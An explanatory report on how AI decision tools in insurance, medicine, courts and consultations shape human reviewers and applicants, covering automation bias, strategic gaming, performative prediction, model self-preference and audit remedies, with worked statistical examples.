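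People who had used the AI continued to make its error after losing access to it. Doing the task alone first did not prevent this, as the last row shows. People who had used the AI were also more likely to classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of its error.

Errors on the critical samples increased during the AI phase, as one would expect if people gradually stopped checking. Tiredness is a less likely explanation because the group without AI did not get worse. Noticing errors in the AI's advice wasn't enough to prevent the problem. In the second experiment, 58% of the people who had used the AI said they had detected such errors, as did about 81% of participants in the third.

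The participants were not doctors, and the unassisted phase followed within minutes, so the experiments don't show how long an inherited bias lasts. They also had no comparison group whose AI made the same number of errors at random, so the claim that people catch fewer systematic errors than random ones is plausible but still needs a direct test. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people inherited bias from AI in a similar way in several other kinds of task.

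### Loss of skill

A reviewer who rarely decides without the machine may also lose the ability to do so. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In procedures without AI, the endoscopists found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in patients or season could account for some of this fall, because the study only compared two periods.

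A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
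| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, the only significant change was the inexperienced group's improvement while they had the AI, which did not last. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in Poland. The two results are therefore compatible, and it remains unclear whether routine use of AI erodes this skill.

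### Time, targets and liability

Even a skilled reviewer needs enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to review each one must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Suppose ten reviewers have six hours a day each, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. They can check 240 cases a day. If a program produces 1,200 a day, they can either check one in five or spend three minutes on each. If a proper check catches 80% of errors, checking one case in five catches only 16% of all errors.

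*Flow-by-Flow* offers only an argument, but *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how many errors an AI reviewer caught at different levels of effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts containing nine financial figures against company filings. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may allocate their effort differently. The burden on reviewers in real institutions is harder to quantify, and the complaint that AI-written drafts take congressional lawyers longer to fix than to write rests on one person's impression.

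Results don't always get worse when people read fewer scans. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support cut the scan-reading workload by 44%, while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. These figures measure the performance of the whole system, not how often radiologists caught the AI's errors.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that which cases a reviewer sees also matters. Many institutions could save time by reviewing only the cases a program is unsure about. But the chatbots that missed 23 psychiatric emergencies rated their confidence as high in every one, so a reviewer who saw only low-confidence answers would have caught none.

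Performance targets could lower the catch rate further by penalising staff who disagree with the machine. The alleged 1% goal for naviHealth's staff would be an example. None of the experiments on doctors and lay people gave reviewers a target, so they provide no estimate of the size of this effect.

How legal liability affects doctors' decisions is also mostly conjecture. According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow wrong advice, and for ignoring available information if they reject correct advice. Which risk matters more to the doctor probably depends on how easily a patient's lawyer could find the rejected advice in the records. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI is cited as a possible factor, but these don't show how liability changes doctors' decisions.

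### Do oversight rules help?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argued that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He found that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the protection these rules depend on. He argued that the rules therefore create a false sense of security, which makes governments readier to adopt flawed algorithms. They also reduce the pressure on suppliers and policymakers to answer for the harm, because there is always a reviewer to blame.

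More recent experiments support a weaker version of the empirical part. Reviewers catch some errors, and how many depends on conditions that an institution can change. In one of Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, people who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy made errors on 29% of the critical samples. People who had read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13%. A general warning also reduced errors in a later experiment, but people who read it still made more errors than people who had no AI.

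Another possible answer to Green is to divide the work of review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the people who check individual cases from those who look for patterns across groups, such as a shift in how a hiring program rates one group of applicants. An error may be obvious in the totals even if it looks reasonable in each file. This helps with spotting systematic errors, but it doesn't answer Green's political point, because an institution could formally create both roles without giving the people in them the time or authority to act.

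The European Union's AI Act also relies on human oversight (Article 14), requiring people to supervise AI in high-impact areas to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Vicente and Matute, the Act also expects users to understand how reliable a tool is and how it may be biased, but current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills supervisors need. Without a required minimum correction rate, a hospital could claim to have human oversight whether its reviewers correct 20% or 80% of a program's errors.

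## How people and other machines adapt to a predictable system

Applicants, doctors and suppliers can also learn how a program decides, including which errors it makes regularly, and adjust what they submit. Suppose a program undervalues any claim whose supporting letter is short. A doctor who notices this can write longer letters, and more of the claims will succeed. If the program instead refuses 5% of valid claims at random, changing the letter will not help.

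When a system's errors are random, people can benefit from trying again. If an LLM refuses a valid claim 30% of the time, and each answer is independent, a claimant who submits it three times has a 97% chance of at least one approval. An insurer can prevent this by limiting resubmissions, but a limit won't stop people from exploiting a regular error, because one well-prepared attempt is enough.

### When a change is worth its cost

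*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this behaviour as a game with two players. An institution publishes a rule for accepting people, and an applicant then changes some of their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The institution wants to judge people by their original features. In the paper's example, children from homes with more books do better at school, but if a school selected pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

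Suppose a school accepts children from homes with at least 100 books. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 come from homes with 100 books, and 80% of them would do well at the school. The other 600 come from homes with 50 books, and 20% of them would do well. Half of the families with 50 books can afford to spend 250 dollars on another 50, and they do. The school now accepts 700 children, and the share of accepted children who will do well falls from 80% to 54%. The 300 children it refuses are just as likely to do well as the 300 whose parents bought books.

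The school could anticipate this by requiring 150 books. If every family can spend exactly 250 dollars, only those that started with 100 books can reach the new threshold. The school accepts the same 400 children as before, although their families each had to buy 50 useless books. But if a quarter of those families can't afford the books, the school refuses 100 children it would originally have accepted, 80 of whom would have done well.

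Hardt and colleagues developed methods for designing decision rules that account for people changing their behaviour to get a better result. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimated costs of gaming were partly wrong. However, they also proved that for some kinds of cost, no efficient method can find even a nearly optimal rule, under a standard assumption in computer science. Keeping the rule secret is also an unreliable way to prevent gaming, because the rule may leak or outsiders may infer it from the decisions.

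### When predictions change the data

A program's decisions can also change the records that its developers use to train the next version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers who seem likely to default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so more of them default. A prediction is "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that the theory of performative prediction makes assumptions about how strongly the data respond to a model, whereas strategic classification starts from what each person stands to gain or lose.

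Suppose that 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the actual default rate by 0.4 points. The bank trains its first model on loans at the ordinary rate and each later model on the defaults that occurred under the previous one:

| Round | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
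| 2 | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 9.7% |

The changes get smaller each time, and the prediction settles at 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the outcomes it produces gives the same model. A bank that compared its predictions with outcomes would then find no error, even though its own pricing caused four in every ten defaults.

If each point of predicted risk raised defaults by 1.2 points instead, the actual rates would be 13.2%, 21.8% and 32.2%, and would keep rising. Retraining settles when a change in one model leads to a smaller change in the next. Perdomo and colleagues proved this for models whose measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions, and showed that retraining can fail to settle if any condition is missing.

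Predictions can also alternate indefinitely. Suppose an app predicts a traffic jam, so drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. The next version of the app, trained on that day's traffic, predicts a clear road, so drivers return and cause a jam. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly affect outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

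The same question arises when developers train a generative model on text or images from earlier models. According to a review also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), repeated retraining leads to a stable model if machine-made material is a small enough share of the training data. But the stable model can still be inaccurate, and any errors it has will persist.

### A loop between people and a model

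People's judgements can also change in response to a model. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot traced a small bias from people to a model and then to other people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

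Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65.3% of the time. Another group of people judged new sets, giving their own answer to each before seeing the program's. Before they saw any of its answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with the program, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" averaged 56.3%, and it reached 61.4% by the last block of trials.

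When people replaced the program in the experiment, the final group's answers did not change significantly. Part of the difference came from how participants regarded the source. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but only 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers told participants that human answers came from an AI, they changed their own answer in 32% of disagreements.

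The program amplified the bias because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it called every set "more sad". If nothing in the data helps to tell cases apart, the best strategy is to always give the most common answer, as with a program trained on an insurer's inconsistent past denials.

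A second experiment compared regular and random errors. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, working with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors of the same average size. Only the biased algorithm shifted people's own estimates, from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. These two effects were equally large, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

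These experiments used simple, low-stakes tasks. They also went through the loop only once, because Glickman and Sharot did not train a second program on the final group's answers.

### Do language models prefer machine-written text?

If LLMs judge applications, people can adapt by having an LLM write theirs. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether this would give them an advantage. They collected descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and summaries of 250 films, all written by people, and had five LLMs write alternatives. The same five models then chose between a human and a machine version of each item, seeing the pair in both orders. People made similar choices without knowing who had written what. The machine-written version won in these shares of choices:

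| | GPT-4's text, judged by people | GPT-4's text, judged by LLMs | GPT-3.5's text, judged by people | GPT-3.5's text, judged by LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap was large for products, smaller for abstracts and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Laurito and colleagues use people's choices to estimate how much better the machine-written text was, and attribute the gap to bias. But only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of text, so the human figures are preliminary. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), the same researchers answer questions about the human-written texts by pointing out that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts.

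Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for a good LLM to avoid a disadvantage. As with the 50 useless books in the school example, people would be paying for a feature that carries no information about what they are offering.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and found no detectable preference among models for their own text. The estimated premium was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The models seemed to favour machine-written text in general, so people may not need the same LLM as the evaluator to benefit, and changing the evaluator model might not help those who write for themselves. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI describes brands, and discloses this as a competing interest.

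In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), by contrast, Xu, Li and Jiang report that models favour résumés they wrote themselves over those written by people or other models. According to a summary by FeedBagel, in simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the evaluator's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Żatuchin's review of other research suggests that such effects vary. In one study of 20 models judging answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured those of others.

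All the models in Laurito and colleagues' data date from 2024 or earlier. Later tests on peer review suggest that style still matters. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers preferred papers written by LLMs, and that human papers scored higher after an LLM had polished them. For *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers reworded 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference to sound more or less confident and left the surrounding text unchanged. Six newer models reviewed both versions and gave significantly higher scores to the confident one, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no significant difference for papers the conference had rejected. This experiment tested confidence rather than machine authorship, so it doesn't show whether the original bias has shrunk.

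Authors and reviewers both already use LLMs to some extent. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites estimates that LLMs had substantially modified up to 17% of reviews at leading machine-learning conferences and that 17.5% of recent computer science abstracts showed signs of LLM use.

### Automating both sides of an insurance claim

Health insurance could develop in the same direction. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patent filings by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group describe technology that could write a request for approval, approve or deny it, appeal a denial and review the appeal. The newsletter acknowledges that patents do not establish that anyone has deployed the technology. The filings show an interest in automating both sides of a dispute, but the likely effects of doing so are conjecture.

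Making appeals easier to file could help patients. In the earlier example of 100,000 denials, patients appealed only 200. If providers' software appealed every denial, the reviews would take 50,000 hours at half an hour each, so the insurer would have a strong reason to automate the reviews too. If the reviewing program shared the first program's errors, it would wrongly deny the same patients again.

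A provider's software and an insurer's program might also adapt to each other. If the provider trained its software on successful requests, the software could learn to describe every patient in terms that the insurer's program tends to approve. The descriptions would then reveal less about who needs care, and the insurer might respond by demanding stronger evidence. A doctor who wrote an honest letter without such software could then get more refusals than before.

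### Machine-written responses to consultations

In a public consultation, people can adapt by sending more responses as well as by changing what they write. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that Britain's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all closely.

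Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 genuine responses to a public consultation raise the same objection. If a campaign adds 10,000 machine-written versions of it, the objection's share rises from 2% to 18%. Even a tool that sorted every response correctly would then mislead officials about public opinion. Stokel-Walker warns that foreign states could flood a consultation in this way. He gives no example of one doing so, though a tool for objecting to British planning applications with AI already exists.

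Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests allowing each citizen only one response. This would stop one person from sending thousands, but officials would have to check people's identities, and many people could still submit text from the same model. Officials could also give less weight to the number of responses and more to their arguments, since a good objection is worth considering even if only one person raises it.

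### When adaptation is slow or useful

Some changes people make in response to a rule are real improvements. If parents who buy extra books to satisfy a rule read them with their children, the children may do better at school. A doctor who learns that an insurer expects a certain test result may order a test that the patient needed anyway. Someone who writes poorly can use an LLM to explain a valid objection to a new law. An institution therefore has to find out whether a change affects the outcome it cares about or only the score.

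Adaptation can also expose an error. If a trivial change to the wording of a claim regularly turns a refusal into an approval, the program is probably responding to something irrelevant. Hospitals that discover this may report it, or the insurer may notice that many letters have suddenly changed in the same way.

People adapt slowly if they don't know the rule and rarely see a decision. A patient might receive one refusal in several years, with little explanation, while a hospital group that submits thousands of claims a month can compare the results. Large organisations will therefore usually learn to avoid a regular error first, and people who apply alone may suffer from it for much longer.

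## Finding harmful differences and limiting them

When a program and the staff it assists regularly disagree, an institution first has to find out which is right. Sometimes it can tell from later events. The best-studied example is bail in the United States, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released.

### Who is right about bail?

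Court records show whether released defendants committed crimes, but not whether jailed defendants would have. If a judge jails ten defendants whom an algorithm would have released, nobody can look up whether those ten would have offended. Released defendants with similar records are an unreliable guide, because the judge may have jailed the ten for a reason the records omit, such as a threat made in the courtroom. This problem, called selective labels, also affects comparisons of triage decisions.

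Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly avoided the problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The records show what all 90 did after release. Researchers can remove the ten whom the algorithm would jail as the riskiest, then compare the crimes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom strict judges released. This method can test only an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judges did, because nobody knows how the people those judges jailed would have behaved.

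In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. But judges may have aims besides preventing crime in general, such as preventing violent crime in particular or reducing racial inequity. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These results address only aims that can be measured with the available data, however. If a judge releases a low-income father because his children depend on him, the decision may look like a bad prediction even though the judge was considering the children's welfare.

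Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested a simpler tool in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores defendants on their age and criminal history, then recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of about 1,900 cases.

Randomisation lets researchers compare errors despite the selective labels, because both groups contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If the judge releases ten fewer such people per 1,000 when the tool is available, the judge must have imposed bail on ten more. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

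The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate, although a trial of this size could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, as would a large language model. In cases where the judge did not see the tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail for 37% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%. Some of the tool's extra errors may therefore come from a stricter threshold rather than worse predictions.

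Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found almost the opposite with another algorithm. When judges overrode it, 90% did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of them did no better than chance. So one court's results are a poor guide to whether judges in another court should defer to a different tool. A better algorithm may also change little in practice. *Man and machine* concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

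### Consistency as a form of fairness

In many disputes, no later event will show who was right, but a program may still have the advantage of treating identical cases identically. If officials refuse 20% of valid claims at random, two people with identical claims have a 32% chance of getting different decisions (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), depending only on who opened the file. Such differences can be large, as with the insurance underwriters whose prices for the same case differed by about 55%. On this view, consistency is a form of fairness, even if the program makes as many errors as the officials.

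The argument is stronger for scoring models than for LLMs, which may give different answers to the same case. It also depends on the program taking account of the right facts. A program that refuses everyone with an unusual illness treats those patients consistently but badly, and no program can distinguish between two people with identical records but different needs. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery may be fairer than a rule that always favours the same type of patient.

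Consistent errors have a practical advantage over random ones, which leave no pattern to search for. Once someone discovers a consistent error, the institution can find everyone it affected.

### When people and machines do better together

Institutions often hope to combine a program's consistency with a person's understanding of the individual case. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results where AI was also tested alone, people working with AI did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations on average, than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The same researchers had found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds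 of AI.

The better of the two is a demanding standard because researchers pick the better performer by its score, which chance may have raised, as in the optimizer's curse. An institution also may not know in advance which one to choose.

Combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in the meta-analysis that Vicente and Matute cited. The experiments differed in many other ways, so neither finding shows what caused the gains. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

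Combining separate answers can work better than having a person revise the machine's answer. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled diagnoses of 2,133 written cases from five LLMs and from physicians who had not seen the models' answers. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models made different errors. Depending on the model, its five suggestions omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it. The models date from 2023–24, so physicians may add less to current ones.

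The possible gain shrinks as errors become more correlated. Suppose a doctor and a program each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a perfect referee chooses between their answers whenever they differ:

| Correlation between their errors | Both wrong | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 83% |

A real referee choosing between a human's answer and a machine's will make mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that above a certain correlation between the two decision-makers, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. Their simple formula for that correlation applies only to decision-makers barely better than chance, so hospitals can't use it to set a limit. The result also doesn't cover discussions in which people and machines reach new answers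 together.

### Why a good average hides rare failures

Suppose one claim in 1,000 concerns a rare illness and a program decides half of those claims wrongly. These errors add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall error rate. A random audit of 3,000 decisions will contain about three such claims and has a 5% chance of containing none. If it contains three and all were decided correctly, that is weak evidence that the program handles the illness well, because a program that gets half of these claims wrong will still get all three right one time in eight.

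To rule out an error rate above *r* with 95% confidence, auditors need *n* error-free cases, where

$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{or roughly}\quad n \ge \frac{3}{r}$$

For an error rate of 1%, auditors need about 300 cases of the rare illness. They can select these cases directly or draw about 300,000 decisions at random to get as many. If each check takes 15 minutes, the targeted audit takes 75 hours and the random audit takes 75,000 hours.

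Three hundred cases is a minimum. A program with a true error rate of 0.2% would still have a 45% chance of making at least one error in the sample, and auditors would then need more cases to show that its rate was below 1%. Three hundred cases are also enough only if auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 20%, then 300 apparently correct decisions rule out only error rates above about 5%. The cases must be distinct too, since 300 rewordings of four medical histories provide much less evidence than the histories of 300 different patients.

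A targeted audit also requires someone to suspect the right kind of case. Complaints, appeals and disagreements with other decision-makers can suggest where to look.

### Remedies before a decision

*Stating priorities* corrects a program that estimates risks well but gives the wrong weight to each kind of mistake. It is easy to state in a prompt how many times worse one kind of mistake is than another, but someone has to choose that ratio and defend it. A crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably choose different ratios. Yamin and colleagues found that capable models generally followed stated ratios, and that specifying the probability threshold directly worked about as well. Without a stated ratio, the weight the models gave each kind of mistake changed with the amount of reasoning, so a routine change of settings could alter who gets care.

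*Abstention* means that the program refers a case to a person instead of deciding it. This takes staff time. If a program refers 10% of 100,000 claims and each takes 15 minutes, people need 2,500 hours to decide them. Abstention can catch errors on cases the program marks as uncertain, but the evidence that LLMs mark the right cases is mixed. The LLMs that Dickerson and colleagues tested on kidney allocation rarely expressed indecision. Training them on a small set of human decisions often helped, but it did not fully match their indecision to people's. A safer rule is to refer whole categories of cases, such as all claims for life-saving treatment, regardless of the program's confidence.

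*Reporting several defensible answers* reveals ambiguity that a single answer would hide. In Zöller and colleagues' experiment, combining all five models clearly improved the chance that the correct diagnosis was among the top five, but ranked it first only about as often as the best single model did. A list may therefore preserve useful differences that a single answer loses. However, someone still has to choose from the list, and a busy official may just take the first option. The method also fails if no model produces the answer that is needed. For example, none of the 26 models marking Thai exam answers consistently applied the strict examiner's reading.

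*Using varied models* catches errors specific to one model or supplier, but requires running and maintaining several systems. Different models also often make the same errors, so an institution should measure how far their errors overlap before paying for more models. A physician can be a better addition than another model. In Zöller and colleagues' data, adding one physician improved even the group of all five models, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

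### Remedies after decisions begin

*Sampling disagreements* means reviewing cases on which two decision-makers differ. Suppose a program decides 2% of 100,000 yes-or-no claims wrongly, and a second model is equally accurate with independent errors. They will disagree on 3,920 claims, which include 1,960 of the program's 2,000 errors. Reviewing 3,920 claims chosen at random would find about 78 of those errors. But if the models share half their errors, the disagreements will include only 1,000 of the program's errors.

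Vernie and Grabmair reduced the disagreements between models' readings of ten EU provisions to 148 representative cases, using about 5 million tokens (units of text), which is cheap compared with lawyers' time. One case exposed a mistake in how Kimi K2.5 had encoded a rule on unfair contract terms. Kimi and GLM-5.1 had both made another mistake about the same rule, but comparing them could not reveal it because they agreed. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the cases on which models agree.

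*Randomly assigning some cases to people* provides a control group. An insurer can send a small random share of claims to staff who don't see the program's output, then have independent doctors assess the staff's decisions and the program's. This can reveal a bias that every model shares, and it still works if the program changes. The Wisconsin trial shows that a working court can randomise whether a judge sees the machine's advice.

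The main drawback of randomly assigning cases to a human or a program is that some people get the less accurate kind of decision by chance. Detecting small differences also requires large groups. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 4% one, an institution needs about 6,700 cases in each group, and far more if it is studying a rare type of case. Randomising the decision itself would fill the gaps left by selective labels. A lender can grant a few randomly chosen loans that its program would refuse and see who repays, but a court could hardly justify releasing apparently dangerous defendants at random.

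*Automatic appeal* sends denials to a second reviewer without the patient having to ask. It catches wrongful denials that nobody would have appealed, but not wrongful approvals. Reviewing every denial takes a lot of staff time, but an insurer can start with a random sample. In the earlier example of 100,000 denials, reviewing 1,000 at half an hour each would take 500 hours and, if the reviewers were right, would estimate the share that were wrongful to within about 3 percentage points. Patients' own appeals left that share almost unknown. The case for automatic appeal rests mainly on this arithmetic rather than on trials.

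*Staged introduction* limits how many people an error can affect before anyone notices it. If the first offices to start are chosen at random, the others provide a comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention earlier studies that used staggered introductions of algorithms in this way. However, people in later offices have to wait for any improvement, and a pilot can miss rare errors. A pilot that decides 1,000 claims a week would need nearly six years to encounter 300 cases of a type that occurs once in every 1,000 claims. A small pilot also won't show what happens once every competitor uses the same model or applicants have learned to adapt.

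*Reversal in bulk* limits the damage from errors that other checks find. The institution needs to store the facts, model version, instructions and threshold behind every decision, so that it can identify and reassess everyone affected. Storage costs little compared with reassessment, which may require thousands of payments or new medical reviews. Money can compensate for a late benefit but can't restore the months a patient spent without rehabilitation. The case for this remedy also rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

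### Shared errors and one-off decisions

Some remedies depend on models disagreeing, and some depend on having many similar cases:

| Remedy | If models err together | For a single crisis or statute |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities | Corrects shared weights, not shared estimates | Suitable |
| Abstention | Works if based on the kind of case, not confidence | Suitable |
| Several defensible answers | Fails if the models share one reading | Suitable |
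| Varied models | Fails | Suitable, with independent people |
| Sampling disagreements | Fails unless people supply one set of answers | Only on drafts or simulated cases |
| Random human decisions | Works | Unsuitable |
| Automatic appeal | Works if people review the refusals | Unsuitable |
| Staged introduction | Works for common errors | Unsuitable for a crisis, sometimes possible for a law |
| Reversal in bulk | Works once someone finds the error | Unsuitable for a crisis, limited for a law |

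A government can test its model on many simulated crises before a real one. During a real crisis, officials can write down their own assessments before they see the model's, so that it doesn't influence them. Asking the model the same question several times will reveal noise, but not a bias that recurs in every answer. If the advice remains doubtful, it is safer to choose a response that the government can later withdraw.

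A legislature usually has more time, so it can have lawyers and several models apply a draft to difficult cases before the vote. Vernie and Grabmair suggest that their method could also compare a statute before and after an amendment to find unintended consequences. The legislature can then introduce the law in one region first or have it expire on a set date unless renewed, but people may still lose money or rights under it before a problem is found.

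### What the rules require

Some rules already require parts of this. The US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21, to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. Where appropriate, agencies must also offer people affected by the AI's decisions a human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum does not apply to private insurers or hospitals.

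Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output or stop it. They can therefore correct individual decisions, but the article doesn't require them to find and reverse every similar one. Arizona's requirement that clinical staff review each denial of prior authorisation comes closer to an automatic appeal, although the review happens before the denial is issued. None of these provisions sets a minimum sample for rare kinds of case, so an institution could comply with all of them and never examine the 300 decisions that would reveal a serious error.
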